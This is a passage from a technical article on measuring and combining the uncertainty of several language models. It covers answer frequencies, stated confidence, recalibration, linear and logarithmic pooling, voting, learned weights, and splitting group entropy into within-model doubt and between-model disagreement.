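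The increase in error varied widely between models. Llama 3.1 70B's error rose from 5.7% to 10.9%, while Gemma 3 4B's rose from 6.2% to 42.1%. If these two models were in one group, the same letter probability would therefore mean different things for each.

**Answer frequencies.** Another way to estimate a member's distribution is to sample answers from it and calculate the share that falls in each class. This requires only the model's text output, and every wording of an answer counts towards its class, including wordings nobody listed beforehand. However, the shares are subject to sampling error. For a true probability p and n independent runs, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.10 for p = 0.3 and n = 20. Halving it takes 80 runs. The error is larger when comparing two members. If both give an answer a true probability of 0.3, the difference between their observed frequencies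 has a standard error of 0.145 with 20 runs each, so they can easily appear to disagree when they don't.

The frequencies also depend on the sampling settings. They estimate the model's own distribution only at a temperature of 1, because lower temperatures favour the answers that are already probable. Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, had four models label the emotion in short texts and pooled ten runs at each of four temperatures: 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1. In such a pool, a one-token answer with a probability of 0.1, against 0.9 for the only alternative, would appear in under 4% of the runs. Of the four temperatures, 1 brought the models' distributions closest to those of human annotators, who often disagree about emotions.

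Answer frequencies also show the overconfidence that comes from post-training. Nakkiran and colleagues drew 50 answers per question at a temperature of 1 and compared the share of the most common answer with how often that answer was right. They tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on two sets of mathematical problems and two sets of factual questions. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered immediately, while many post-trained models were overconfident.

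Their explanation starts from the loss that a base model minimises in training. Suppose a model gives its most likely answer 70% on a class of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Lowering the 70% would reduce the loss, and training should find this easy improvement if the model can predict how its own answers will be distributed. Training that rewards preferred or correct responses removes this pressure to match confidence to accuracy. This explanation fits a comparison of three models with a common origin. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example responses were better calibrated than a third version that had also gone through direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

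**Stated percentages.** The simplest method is to ask a model how likely an answer is to be correct. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about each of the four options in turn. For the post-trained models in chat format, the stated percentages had an average calibration error of 61%, nearly three times that of the letter probabilities. A model that answered "100%" for every option would have an error of 75%, since only one option in four is right. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier work in which stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities. The results may differ because their study also asked about the wrong options.

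When a model is asked about each answer separately, its percentages may not sum to 100, and rescaling them can make an extremely overconfident model look uncertain. For example, a model that gives 95% to each of three answers ends up with a third on each, which is the highest possible entropy. Asking for all the percentages at once, with the instruction that they sum to 100, avoids this problem but doesn't remove the overconfidence.

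A model's confidence also depends on who seems to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer in either the model's turn or the user's turn. Stated confidence was 18 percentage points higher on average when the answer appeared to be the model's own. In a group, this bias would inflate disagreement if each model rated its own answer as its own and the other models' answers as someone else's. Presenting every candidate answer as the user's text remedies this, and it also reduced calibration error by 18 points on average.

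### Models that reason before answering

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The probability of an answer y is then an average over all the reasoning texts r that the model might write:

p(y | x) = Σ p(r | x) p(y | x, r).

The token probabilities at the end of a single run give only p(y | x, r) for the one r that the model wrote. By then the reasoning has usually determined the answer. Suppose a model concludes A in 70% of its runs and B in the rest, and each time gives that conclusion a probability of 0.99. Every run looks nearly certain, although the model's real distribution is about 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. Cross-scoring A and B straight after the question doesn't help either, because it measures how the model would answer without reasoning, which isn't how it will answer the user.

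The fraction of complete runs that end in a given answer estimates the model's probability for that answer, provided each run starts afresh from the question. If token probabilities are available, the software can also cross-score the candidates at the end of every run and average the results, but this reduces the sampling error very little when the probabilities at the end of each run are near 0 or 1.

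These frequencies describe what the model does, but they may be poorly calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues found that when base models reasoned about math problems, their most common answer was right more often than its share of the runs suggested. On a set of grade-school problems, it was almost always right even when its lead was small. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on that set, but overconfident on a harder one. The frequency of a member's most common answer may therefore need to be raised on easy questions and lowered on hard ones.

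### What commercial interfaces still return

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can get all of its token probabilities, but companies with commercial models have been restricting theirs. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for token probabilities unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship, and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer that setting, so they do not return token probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it, but the probabilities would then be for the model answering without reasoning.

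Even where the setting exists, it may not work reliably. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users tested several earlier models with reasoning switched off. GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives per token, but GPT-5.2 produced a server error when asked for more than one. These interfaces also report only on tokens that the model generates, which can be enough for option letters but not for cross-scoring, where the user supplies the answer.

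Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, the Chinese edition of a page on using Claude through software written for OpenAI's models, lists the parameter for token probabilities as ignored. Measuring answer frequencies requires a temperature of 1, and Claude models from version 4.7 onwards reject any lower setting. They also fix top-p at 0.99, which normally means that at each step the model samples only from the most probable tokens that together make up 99% of the probability. A rare answer may therefore never appear, however many times the model is run. Each request returns one answer, so twenty runs take twenty requests.

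It is less clear whether Google's models still provide token probabilities. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* explains how to request them through Vertex AI, its cloud platform, and gives an example that restricts the answer to "Positive", "Negative" or "Neutral". But users of Google's developer forum report that newer models no longer return them. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, one user quotes an error message stating that the feature is unsupported for previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, where it had worked until that day. *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned the probabilities, although a user in the other thread had lost them for version 2.5 as well. These forum posts are individual reports, not statements by Google.

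A mixed group that includes the strongest commercial models will therefore mostly have to rely on answer frequencies. This may be less of a drawback than it seems. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, tested 21 uncertainty methods on five models with trivia questions, mathematical problems and programming tasks. The two methods that performed best overall compare sampled answers with one another and need only text. However, these tests measured the uncertainty of single models, and in a group, sampling error also makes members seem to disagree more than they do. If only some members offer token probabilities, using frequencies for all of them at least avoids adding a difference in method to the differences between members.

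### Recalibrating each member

If models are overconfident to different degrees, each model's probabilities can be corrected separately before they are combined. This requires held-out questions with known answers, which should resemble the questions the combined models will face and must not be reused to test the result.

Temperature scaling is the simplest correction. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. T is the value that minimizes the average loss on the held-out questions, and it is above 1 for an overconfident member. With T = 2, model 3's distribution of 0.01, 0.89 and 0.10 becomes 0.07, 0.69 and 0.23. Temperature scaling never changes the order of the answers, so it cannot remove a preference for one option letter. It also leaves a frequency of zero at zero, which makes the loss infinite whenever the right answer did not appear in the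 member's runs. Frequencies therefore need smoothing first.

Other corrections adjust each category separately. Inoshita and colleagues compared temperature scaling with two of these on their emotion labels. Bias correction subtracts the amount by which a model overuses a label on average. Isotonic regression fits a curve for each label that maps the model's frequencies to the observed ones and never falls as the model's frequency rises. They fitted each method on four fifths of 2,000 texts and tested it on the remaining fifth, rotating through all five parts. The figures below are the average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the human labels, so lower is better:

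| Model | No correction | Temperature scaling | Bias correction | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.558 | 0.546 | 0.505 | 0.491 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.562 | 0.559 | 0.518 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.584 | 0.572 | 0.518 | 0.500 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.453 | 0.449 | 0.487 | 0.471 |

Isotonic regression helped three of the models most but made Qwen3-8B worse. Qwen3-8B was already the closest to the human labels and had less systematic bias to remove. Each model therefore needs its own correction method, chosen by testing on questions not used for fitting, and the options should include no correction.

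The target in that experiment was the spread of human opinion, not the right answer, so the gains may differ in size on factual questions. Corrections for each category also require categories that recur, such as option letters or fixed labels. In open questions the candidates change every time, so a correction learned for "Kigali" doesn't help with the next question. Temperature scaling still works there because it needs only one number per member.

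## Combining the probabilities into one distribution

Each of the three example models now has a distribution over the answers A, B and C: (0.80, 0.15, 0.05), (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) and (0.01, 0.89, 0.10). Statisticians have long studied how to merge such distributions, originally to combine the opinions of human experts. Genest and Zidek (1986), in *Combining Probability Distributions*, sorted the solutions proposed by then into a taxonomy.

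### Arithmetic and geometric averages

The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic average of the members' probabilities:

p_lin(y) = Σ w_m p_m(y).

The logarithmic pool is the weighted geometric average, rescaled to sum to one:

p_log(y) = (1/Z) Π p_m(y)^(w_m),

where Z is the sum of the products over all answers. In both formulas the weights w_m are non-negative and sum to one. With three equally weighted members, the geometric average is a cube root. For A it is (0.80 × 0.70 × 0.01)^(1/3) = 0.178, and for B and C it is 0.299 and 0.079. Dividing by their sum, 0.556, gives the second row:

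| Pool | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.503 | 0.413 | 0.083 |
| Logarithmic | 0.319 | 0.538 | 0.143 |

The linear pool ranks A first, but the logarithmic pool ranks B first because model 3's probability of 0.01 for A greatly lowers A's pooled probability. If model 3 had given A 0.05 and B 0.85, the logarithmic pool would rank A first, by 0.448 to 0.435, while the linear pool's probability for A would rise only to 0.517. If any model gives an answer a probability of zero, the logarithmic pool also gives it zero, regardless of the other models' probabilities.

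The logarithmic and linear pools both minimise an average KL divergence between the pool and its members, but they take the divergence in opposite directions. The logarithmic pool minimises the average of KL(pool‖member), as *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) notes. This divergence is large when the pool gives substantial probability to an answer to which a member gives almost none. The linear pool minimises the average of KL(member‖pool), which is large when the pool gives almost no probability to an answer to which a member gives high probability.

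Suppose that one member splits its probability evenly between A and B, and another splits it evenly between A and C. The linear pool assigns 0.5 to A and 0.25 each to B and C, with an entropy of 1.5 bits. The logarithmic pool assigns all the probability to A, so its entropy is zero, although each member's distribution has an entropy of 1 bit. That certainty is reasonable if the members' zeros reflect good evidence against B and C, but reckless if they only mean that an answer never came up in ten runs.

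### What the linear pool guarantees

Two requirements lead to the linear pool. The group's probability for an event should depend only on the members' probabilities for that event, and if all members have the same distribution, the group should have it too. Dietrich and List (2014) explain in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that when there are more than two possible outcomes, only linear pools meet both requirements. In a linear pool, a member's weight can vary from question to question, but it must be the same for every answer to a given question, since otherwise the group's probabilities may not sum to 1.

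Dietrich and List consider the linear pool defensible as a fair procedure but not as a way to use the members' evidence well. Even the requirement that the pool keep a probability on which all members agree can waste evidence. Suppose two members both start from 50% on a yes/no question, see independent pieces of evidence, and arrive at 80%. Each piece of evidence favours "yes" by 4 to 1, so together they favour it by 16 to 1 and the right probability is 94%, but both pools give 80%.

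In *The Opinion Pool*, Stone (1961) asked when a decision based on a linear pool is at least as good, under the actual probabilities, as the worst decision any member would have made alone. He proved this weak guarantee only under extra conditions, one set of which applies to groups of two.

The guarantee for loss, −log₂ of the probability given to the right answer, is simpler. Neither pool ever has a higher loss than its members have on average. For the example, in bits:

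| Right answer | Members' average loss | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.49 | 0.99 | 1.65 |
| B | 1.74 | 1.27 | 0.90 |
| C | 3.66 | 3.58 | 2.81 |

The logarithmic pool improves on the members' average loss by 0.85 bits whichever answer is right, because the improvement equals −log₂ Z, which is the same for every answer. The linear pool's improvement ranges from 1.50 bits if A is right to 0.07 bits if C is right. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* describes the logarithmic pool as the rule with the largest improvement in the worst case. A pool can still do worse than its best member. For example, if B is right, model 3 alone has a loss of only 0.17 bits.

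The entropy of the linear pool is never lower than the average entropy of its members. In the example, the linear pool has an entropy of 1.32 bits, while the three members average 0.86 bits. This makes the linear pool a cautious summary of a group, and its entropy, called the group entropy, serves as the group's total uncertainty. The entropy of the logarithmic pool can be lower than the members' average, as the example with the two half-certain members showed.

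### What the logarithmic pool guarantees

For a yes/no question, the logarithmic pool averages the members' log-odds:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = Σ w_m ln(p_m/(1 − p_m)).

For a yes/no question, the logarithmic pool averages the members' log-odds. Log-odds measure the strength of evidence, so *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) interprets the result as the belief of a hypothetical expert whose evidence has the average strength of the members' evidence. If one member gives "yes" a probability of 0.001 and another gives it 0.5, the logarithmic pool gives it about 0.03 and the linear pool gives it 0.25. If its probability is well calibrated, the member at 0.001 has very strong evidence against "yes", while the member at 0.5 has no evidence either way.

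Averaging suits members that all have the same evidence but interpret it differently. If each member has different evidence, Dietrich and List recommend multiplying the probabilities without taking a root. In the running example, with no answer favoured at the start, multiplication gives B 0.81 and A 0.17. Language models have learned from much of the same text, so multiplying their probabilities would count the same evidence several times.

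The logarithmic pool gives the same result whether software applies the same Bayesian update to each member before combining them or to the combined distribution afterwards. Suppose that a search turns up a document that is four times as likely to exist if A is right as if B or C is. With the logarithmic pool, A ends up at 0.65 in either order. With the linear pool, A ends up at 0.80 if the software combines first and 0.63 if it updates first. Genest's *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* shows that, under certain regularity conditions, only the logarithmic pool gives the same result in both orders. In practice, this property matters when software does the updating with explicit likelihoods. If the models read the document themselves, they may not all change their probabilities by the same factor.

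*Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) points out that deleting an answer from the list doesn't change the ratios between the remaining answers' probabilities in a logarithmic pool. Rescaling the raw scores from cross-scoring, which changed the winner of the arithmetic average, also doesn't affect the logarithmic pool, because each member's total is a constant factor that cancels out.

The result of a logarithmic pool depends on how the answers were grouped, whereas a linear pool gives two answers the same total probability whether they are merged before or after pooling. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes this contrast and reports that no formula can both handle merging consistently and give the same result whether updating happens before or after pooling. The exception is a formula that copies one member's distribution and ignores the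 rest. The paper also cites critics who consider such tests misplaced, because a group's distribution is not one individual's belief and need not behave like one.

Consistency under merging matters for language models because the grouping step can wrongly split one answer into two. Suppose it splits answer A into two wordings. Model 1 gives them probabilities of 0.79 and 0.01, model 2 gives them 0.01 and 0.69, and model 3 gives each 0.005. Their total in the linear pool is still 0.503, but in the logarithmic pool it falls from 0.319 to 0.150 because two of the three models give each wording a probability of at most 0.01.

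Estimating probabilities from answer frequencies causes a similar problem. A model that gives A a probability of 0.01 will not produce it in 82% of batches of twenty runs, and the software then has to smooth the zero. Suppose that model 3's twenty runs yield B eighteen times and C twice. Adding 0.1 to each count gives A a probability of 0.27 in the logarithmic pool, while adding 1 gives it 0.43, almost the same as B. The arbitrary smoothing constant then affects the result more than the evidence about A from the runs does.

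### Sharpening a linear pool

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that a linear pool of differing calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated and too cautious (not sharp enough) whenever more than one forecast has positive weight.

Averaging the probabilities of calibrated models can give an underconfident result. In a set of yes/no questions where half the answers are "yes", one model always gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, so it is calibrated but uninformative. The other gives it 0.9 or 0.1 and is also calibrated. Their average is 0.7 or 0.3, but when it is 0.7, the answer is "yes" 90% of the time. This happens because averaging counts the first model's lack of information as evidence for an even split. The logarithmic pool is also underconfident here, at 0.75.

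Ranjan and Gneiting correct the average by passing it through the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 with a shape set by two parameters, α and β. When α = β = 1, the average stays the same. Equal values above 1 push probabilities away from 0.5. With α = β = 5, an average of 0.7 becomes 0.90 and an average of 0.3 becomes 0.10, as required in the example. In practice, α, β and the weights are estimated from questions with known answers. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) extends the method from yes/no events to numerical quantities and notes that it can also recalibrate a single forecast.

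For more than two answers, temperature scaling with T below 1 sharpens the pool similarly. With T = 0.5, the linear pool of the running example changes from 0.503, 0.413 and 0.083 to 0.588, 0.396 and 0.016. For yes/no questions, sharpening with α = β doesn't change how the questions rank by uncertainty, so it can improve calibration but not AUROC.

The right amount of sharpening depends on how much the members' information overlaps, a relationship that Satopää modelled for groups of forecasters. When two members each give an answer 80%, the combined probability should stay at 80% if their evidence is identical but rise to 94% if it is independent. Nobody knows how much the training data of commercial models overlaps, so the amount of sharpening has to be estimated from held-out questions.

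A mixed group of language models may not need sharpening. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) cites evidence that linear pooling can improve calibration when the individual forecasts are overconfident. Many post-trained models are overconfident, and pooling offsets some of this by flattening the combined distribution. Recalibrating each model first removes that overconfidence, so the pool is then likely to be underconfident. The pool therefore needs its own calibration check, even if every model in it has passed one.

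When answers are numerical, another remedy is to average the models' quantiles. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) explains that the result is sharper than the linear pool. It can also be misleading. If one model dates an event to about 1900 and another to about 1950, each give or take five years, the averaged quantiles centre on 1925, to which both models assign almost no probability. The linear pool has two separate peaks, which show the conflict.

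### Voting

A majority vote is a linear pool in which each member gives its favourite answer a probability of 1 and every other answer 0. In the running example, the votes are A, A and B, so A gets 0.667, B gets 0.333 and C gets 0.

A vote ignores how sure each member is, so it can pick a different answer than the linear pool of the full distributions would. If models 1 and 2 had given A 0.51 and B 0.49, and model 3 had given A 0.01 and B 0.99, the vote would still be two to one for A, but the linear pool would give B 0.66. If the members' probabilities are too poor to be worth averaging, ignoring them may be harmless, or even helpful.

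A vote can also do worse than the best member. Mehrabi, Haeri Boroujeni and Razi (2026), in *From Talking Words to Sharing Thoughts*, derive the condition for one strong member and two weaker ones that make independent errors. If the strong member has accuracy p, above 0.5, the vote is less accurate than that member when the other two each fall below

(p − √(p(1 − p))) / (2p − 1).

If one model has an accuracy of p = 0.8 and the models err independently, adding two others that share the same accuracy improves the majority vote only if that accuracy is above 67%. Two models with an accuracy of 60% would lower the vote's accuracy to 74%, so a user would do better to ignore them.

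### Following the most confident member

The software can take the answer of the most certain model instead of averaging. In the running example that is model 3, which gives B a probability of 0.89. The reported uncertainty is then model 3's entropy of 0.55 bits, compared with 1.32 bits for the linear pool.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Luq*, applied this rule to biographies, which are too long to group into a list of answers. They drew several biographies of the same person from each model, used an NLI model to estimate how well each sentence was supported by the other samples, and turned the average into an uncertainty score. For each person they then kept the text from the model with the lowest score. The models are now obsolete, but the pattern in the results is still informative:

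| Models | Factuality of the best one | Factuality of the selection |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 70B, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Vicuna 33B | 47.2% | 52.8% |
| GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Vicuna 33B | 67.3% | 67.4% |
| GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Yi 34B | 72.1% | 76.6% |

Selection helped when the models were about equally good. When GPT-3.5 was much better than the other two, it supplied 92% of the texts and there was almost no gain. The gain in the last row may come from replacing GPT-4's refusals rather than from better judgement of uncertainty. GPT-4 refused about 13% of the requests, and Zhang and colleagues scored each refusal as 0% factual and 100% uncertain, so another model's text automatically replaced it. If those replacements were only a third correct, they would account for the whole improvement.

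As Zhang and colleagues point out, choosing the least uncertain model always lowers the reported uncertainty but doesn't always improve factuality. With a poor uncertainty measure, this method scored 43.3%, while the best single model scored 47.2%. The lowest of several noisy scores also tends to be too low, because it is often one that erred downwards by chance. In a group of different models, the method favours the most overconfident one unless their confidence scores are first put on a common scale.

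### Weights from past performance

Equal weights are a reasonable default when nothing is known about the models. If held-out questions are available, one can instead choose the weights that minimise the pool's average loss on them, −log₂ Σ w_m p_m(right answer).

The best weights depend on how well the members complement each other as well as on how good each one is. Suppose that on four held-out questions, one member assigns the right answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.05, and another assigns it 0.6 every time. Their average losses are 1.19 and 0.74 bits. The best linear pool still gives the first member a weight of 0.32, and its loss is 0.70 bits, lower than that of either member alone. The first member raises the pool's probability for the right answer on three questions, and the second keeps it from falling too low on the fourth.

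The weights are easy to find because the pool's log score is a concave function of them, so any local optimum is also a global one. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) proves this for a family of pools that includes the logarithmic one. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* studies the harder problem of learning a logarithmic pool's weights as questions arrive one at a time. In that setting, a single near-zero probability on a right answer can cause an arbitrarily large loss.

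Estimating weights reliably is harder. Four questions are far too few, because weights fitted to a small sample partly reflect luck. Weights fitted on trivia questions may also be wrong for medical ones. A second held-out set can show whether the fitted weights do better than equal ones.

### Weights that depend on the subject and the pattern of agreement

With enough labelled questions, a member's weight can vary with the subject, and even with which other members agree with it. Mehrabi and colleagues built such a system for multiple-choice questions, borrowing the idea of message passing from error-correcting codes, in which a decoder repeatedly checks unreliable bits against each other. It works as follows:

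1. Each model reads the question once, and the software records its probabilities for the option letters.
2. If all the models favour the same option, the software combines them immediately. Otherwise it classifies the disagreement, for instance by whether only one model dissents and how confident the models are.
3. A temperature above 1 flattens each distribution, because models that are nearly certain would otherwise hardly respond to the others.
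4. Each model receives several "messages", which are weighted averages of the other models' distributions. Every message uses a different criterion for the weights, such as accuracy in the subject, the lead of the favourite option over the second, or how often a model has been right when it disagreed with the receiving model.
5. The software multiplies the model's initial distribution by the messages, each raised to a power α between 0 and 1, and repeats the exchange.
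6. It sharpens the results and takes a weighted linear pool, again with weights based on past accuracy.

The exponent α reduces the influence of weak models on strong ones. In the simplest setting, each model's score is its odds of being right in this subject multiplied by its confidence, and its α is one minus its share of the group's total score. For three equally confident models with accuracies of 80%, 60% and 60%, the odds are 4, 1.5 and 1.5. The first model's α is then 0.43 and the others' is 0.79, so the messages change the first model less.

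Mehrabi and colleagues tested specialised and general models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Besides MMLU, they used MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MedMCQA, from medical entrance exams. The strongest rivals were versions of a method in which models exchange text. Accuracy in percent:

| | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
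| Best single model | 77.61 | 53.90 | 33.84 | 55.22 |
| Majority vote | 73.51 | 51.02 | 37.26 | 57.47 |
| Best rival | 79.18 | 54.78 | 40.54 | 60.04 |
| Message passing | 79.80 | 55.36 | 43.64 | 62.83 |

The vote was worse than the best single model on the first two tests, as expected from the threshold formula for a group with weak members. Message passing was the most accurate on all four tests, and its combining step took under 0.2 milliseconds. On MMLU-Pro, it used about 360 tokens per question, compared with 19,000 for the strongest alternative.

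On GPQA, Mehrabi and colleagues' result is 3.1 points above the best rival's. That is about six of the 198 questions in the version they used, which is within the range of chance. The larger "10.81%" improvement they highlight compares their result with a baseline of 32.83%.

More seriously, Mehrabi and colleagues do not state which questions the past accuracies came from, and they tested on every question in that version of GPQA. Following the member with the best record for each question, without any messages, scored 40.61%, although no single model exceeded 33.84%. If the records included the test questions, they would have inflated both this result and the final one.

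It is also unclear how much the elaborate design helps. Using only one of the criteria gave 78.8% to 79.5% accuracy on MMLU, within a point of the full system. Mehrabi and colleagues did not compare the system with an equal-weight linear pool or a pool with weights fitted to held-out loss, so part of its advantage over voting may come from using probabilities. They also measured accuracy, not calibration. Several messages contain the same models' opinions, and multiplying the messages counts those opinions repeatedly, so the final probabilities would need recalibration before anyone used them to measure uncertainty.

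### Choosing a rule

The equal-weight linear pool is the safest choice for measuring how unsure a group is. It keeps every answer to which some member gives substantial probability, works when some answer frequencies are zero, and does not change too much when the grouping step splits an answer in two. Most applications still focus on it, according to *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*.

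Anyone who will act on a probability, such as the chance that an answer is right, should fit the weights and the sharpening to held-out questions. The logarithmic pool is a serious competitor for this purpose, and *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* cites studies in which it performed very well on real forecasts. It requires trustworthy small probabilities from its members, which usually means cross-scoring and recalibrating them. Message passing requires the most data, because it uses a record for each model in each subject and for each pattern of agreement.

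Voting is still useful when each model returns only a single answer. Long texts can't be averaged, but an ensemble can use the text from its most confident model if the models' confidence scores are comparable.

A group can use one rule to select its answer and another to measure its uncertainty. In the running example, it can choose B using the logarithmic pool and still report that B's probability under the linear pool is only 0.413.

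## Splitting group uncertainty into doubt within models and disagreement between them

The linear pool in the running example has an entropy of 1.32 bits. The same entropy could come from three hesitant models that agree or from more confident models that disagree. An exact identity splits the group entropy into a part due to doubt within models and a part due to disagreement between them.

### The entropy identity

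The derivation starts from the Kullback–Leibler divergence of one member from the linear pool:

KL(p_m‖p_lin) = Σ p_m(y) log₂ (p_m(y)/p_lin(y)).

This is the extra loss, in bits, from using the pool's probabilities when the answers actually follow member m's. Splitting the logarithm gives

KL(p_m‖p_lin) = −Σ p_m(y) log₂ p_lin(y) − H(p_m).

The first term on the right is the cross-entropy, the pool's average loss on answers drawn from member m. Now take the weighted average over all members. Since Σ w_m p_m(y) is p_lin(y) by definition, the cross-entropies average to −Σ p_lin(y) log₂ p_lin(y), which is the group entropy. Rearranging the terms gives the identity:

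H(p_lin) = Σ w_m H(p_m) + Σ w_m KL(p_m‖p_lin).

The first sum is the within-model part, the average entropy of the members. The second is the between-model part, which is zero only if all members with positive weight have the same distribution. For the running example, in bits:

| | Entropy | Divergence from the pool | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 1.16 |
| Model 2 | 1.16 | 0.15 | 1.31 |
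| Model 3 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 1.50 |
| Average | 0.86 | 0.46 | 1.32 |

Model 3 has the least internal uncertainty, but it accounts for more than two thirds of the disagreement between models. The individual divergences therefore show which model differs most from the others, as well as how much the models disagree.

The between-model part is the generalized Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which allows any number of members and any weights. For two equally weighted members, it reduces to the Jensen–Shannon divergence that Li and colleagues computed token by token.

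The disagreement term is also the mutual information between the answer and the model that gave it. Suppose we pick one of the three models at random and draw an answer from it. Before we see the answer, our uncertainty about which model it came from is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If the answer is A, the probability that it came from model 3 falls below 1%, and if it is B, that probability rises to 72%. Seeing the answer reduces our uncertainty about the model to 1.12 bits on average, so the mutual information is 0.46 bits.

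The formula comes from Bayesian machine learning, where a network's parameters are treated as random. Jain and Bates trace it to work by MacKay in 1992 and point out that it requires this treatment. *LM-Polygraph* (2023), a software library of uncertainty methods, describes mutual information as a measure for slightly different versions of a model. In a mixed group, only the choice of member is random, so the formula holds without any assumption about a posterior. The usual name for the between-model part, "epistemic uncertainty", does depend on such assumptions. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) describes this part as a measure of conflict more than of ignorance, and *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) also disputes the name.

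The identity requires a linear pool. With the logarithmic pool, the group's entropy minus the members' average can be negative. The difference was −1 bit for the two half-certain members who shared only answer A.

Each member's probabilities must also sum to one. Vashurin and colleagues subtract entropies computed from unrescaled scores, which can distort the result slightly. Suppose three members' listed answers total 0.50, 0.30 and 0.60, as in the example before rescaling, but each member divides its total among the answers in the same proportions. The members agree completely about the listed answers, yet the subtraction gives a disagreement of −0.06 bits.

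### Groups that the split can and cannot tell apart

The table compares the running example with three other groups of three equally weighted members. All values are in bits.

| Members' probabilities for A, B and C | Group entropy | Within models | Between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 1.32 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| All three: 0.503, 0.413, 0.083 | 1.32 | 1.32 | 0 |
| Two certain of A, one certain of B | 0.92 | 0 | 0.92 |
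| All three: 0.02, 0.96, 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0 |

The running example and the group of identical hesitant members have the same linear pool, so no score computed from the pool alone can distinguish them. The split can, because only the running example has disagreement between models. Someone could then investigate why model 3 dissents.

The group whose members are certain has less total uncertainty than either of these, but the most disagreement in the table. A system that reviews only questions with high group entropy could therefore miss this disagreement.

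The members that all favour B have low scores throughout. If the right answer is A, each has a loss of 5.64 bits, but neither part of the split indicates the error. Identical hesitant members can also mislead. Sun and colleagues label high doubt within models and low disagreement between them "Multiple reasonable answers exist", but the members may all be ignorant of the one right answer. The within-model part then contains epistemic uncertainty that every member shares, as Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note.

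How to use the two parts also depends on whether one model or the combined group will answer the user, a distinction made in *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026). If a developer will deploy only one of several plausible models, disagreement adds to the risk because the developer may pick the wrong one. If the combined group answers, uncertainty about which model to choose no longer applies, and the disagreement becomes part of the group's own entropy.

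### Other measures on the same numbers

Vashurin and colleagues derive a family of disagreement measures by varying two things: the loss function, and which distribution plays the part of the truth. With log loss, there are three versions:

- The between-model part is the expected extra loss from using the pool when a randomly chosen member is right.
- Reverse mutual information is the expected extra loss from using a randomly chosen member when the pool is right. It averages KL(pool‖member) instead of KL(member‖pool).
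- The average pairwise divergence is the expected extra loss from using one randomly chosen member when another, chosen independently, is right. It always equals the sum of the other two.

Changing the loss function gives two more measures of disagreement. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, written as 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. Under this score, disagreement is the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the answers. The zero–one loss depends only on whether the most probable answer is correct. Under this loss, disagreement is the average of the members' highest probabilities minus the highest probability in the pool. In the running example, this is (0.80 + 0.70 + 0.89)/3 − 0.503 = 0.293.

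The last column below shows what happens when model 3's probability for A drops from 0.01 to 0.001 and the difference goes to B.

| Measure | Running example | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Between-model part | 0.46 bits | 0.48 bits |
| Reverse mutual information | 0.96 bits | 1.50 bits |
| Average pairwise divergence | 1.42 bits | 1.99 bits |
| Variance of probabilities | 0.238 | 0.244 |
| Difference of top probabilities | 0.293 | 0.299 |

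Reverse mutual information and the pairwise divergence are very sensitive to tiny probabilities. Both would be infinite if model 3 gave A a probability of exactly zero, so they are unsuitable for answer frequencies from twenty runs unless the zeros are smoothed first. They are better suited to cross-scored probabilities that have been checked, when it matters that a model almost excludes an answer the others favour.

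The between-model part stays finite because the pool contains every member. Yu and colleagues point out that with K equally weighted members, the pool's probability for an answer is at least 1/K times any member's. Each member's divergence from the pool therefore never involves dividing a positive probability by zero, and it is at most log₂ K.

Variance depends mainly on large differences in probability and barely changes if a small probability is 0.001 instead of 0.01. The difference of top probabilities is zero whenever all members favour the same answer, even if their confidence differs greatly. For example, if one member gives X 0.99 and another gives it 0.51, with the rest on Y in both cases, it is zero, although the variance is 0.115 and the between-model part is 0.27 bits. The difference of top probabilities is therefore suitable for someone who only wants to know whether the members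 favour different answers.

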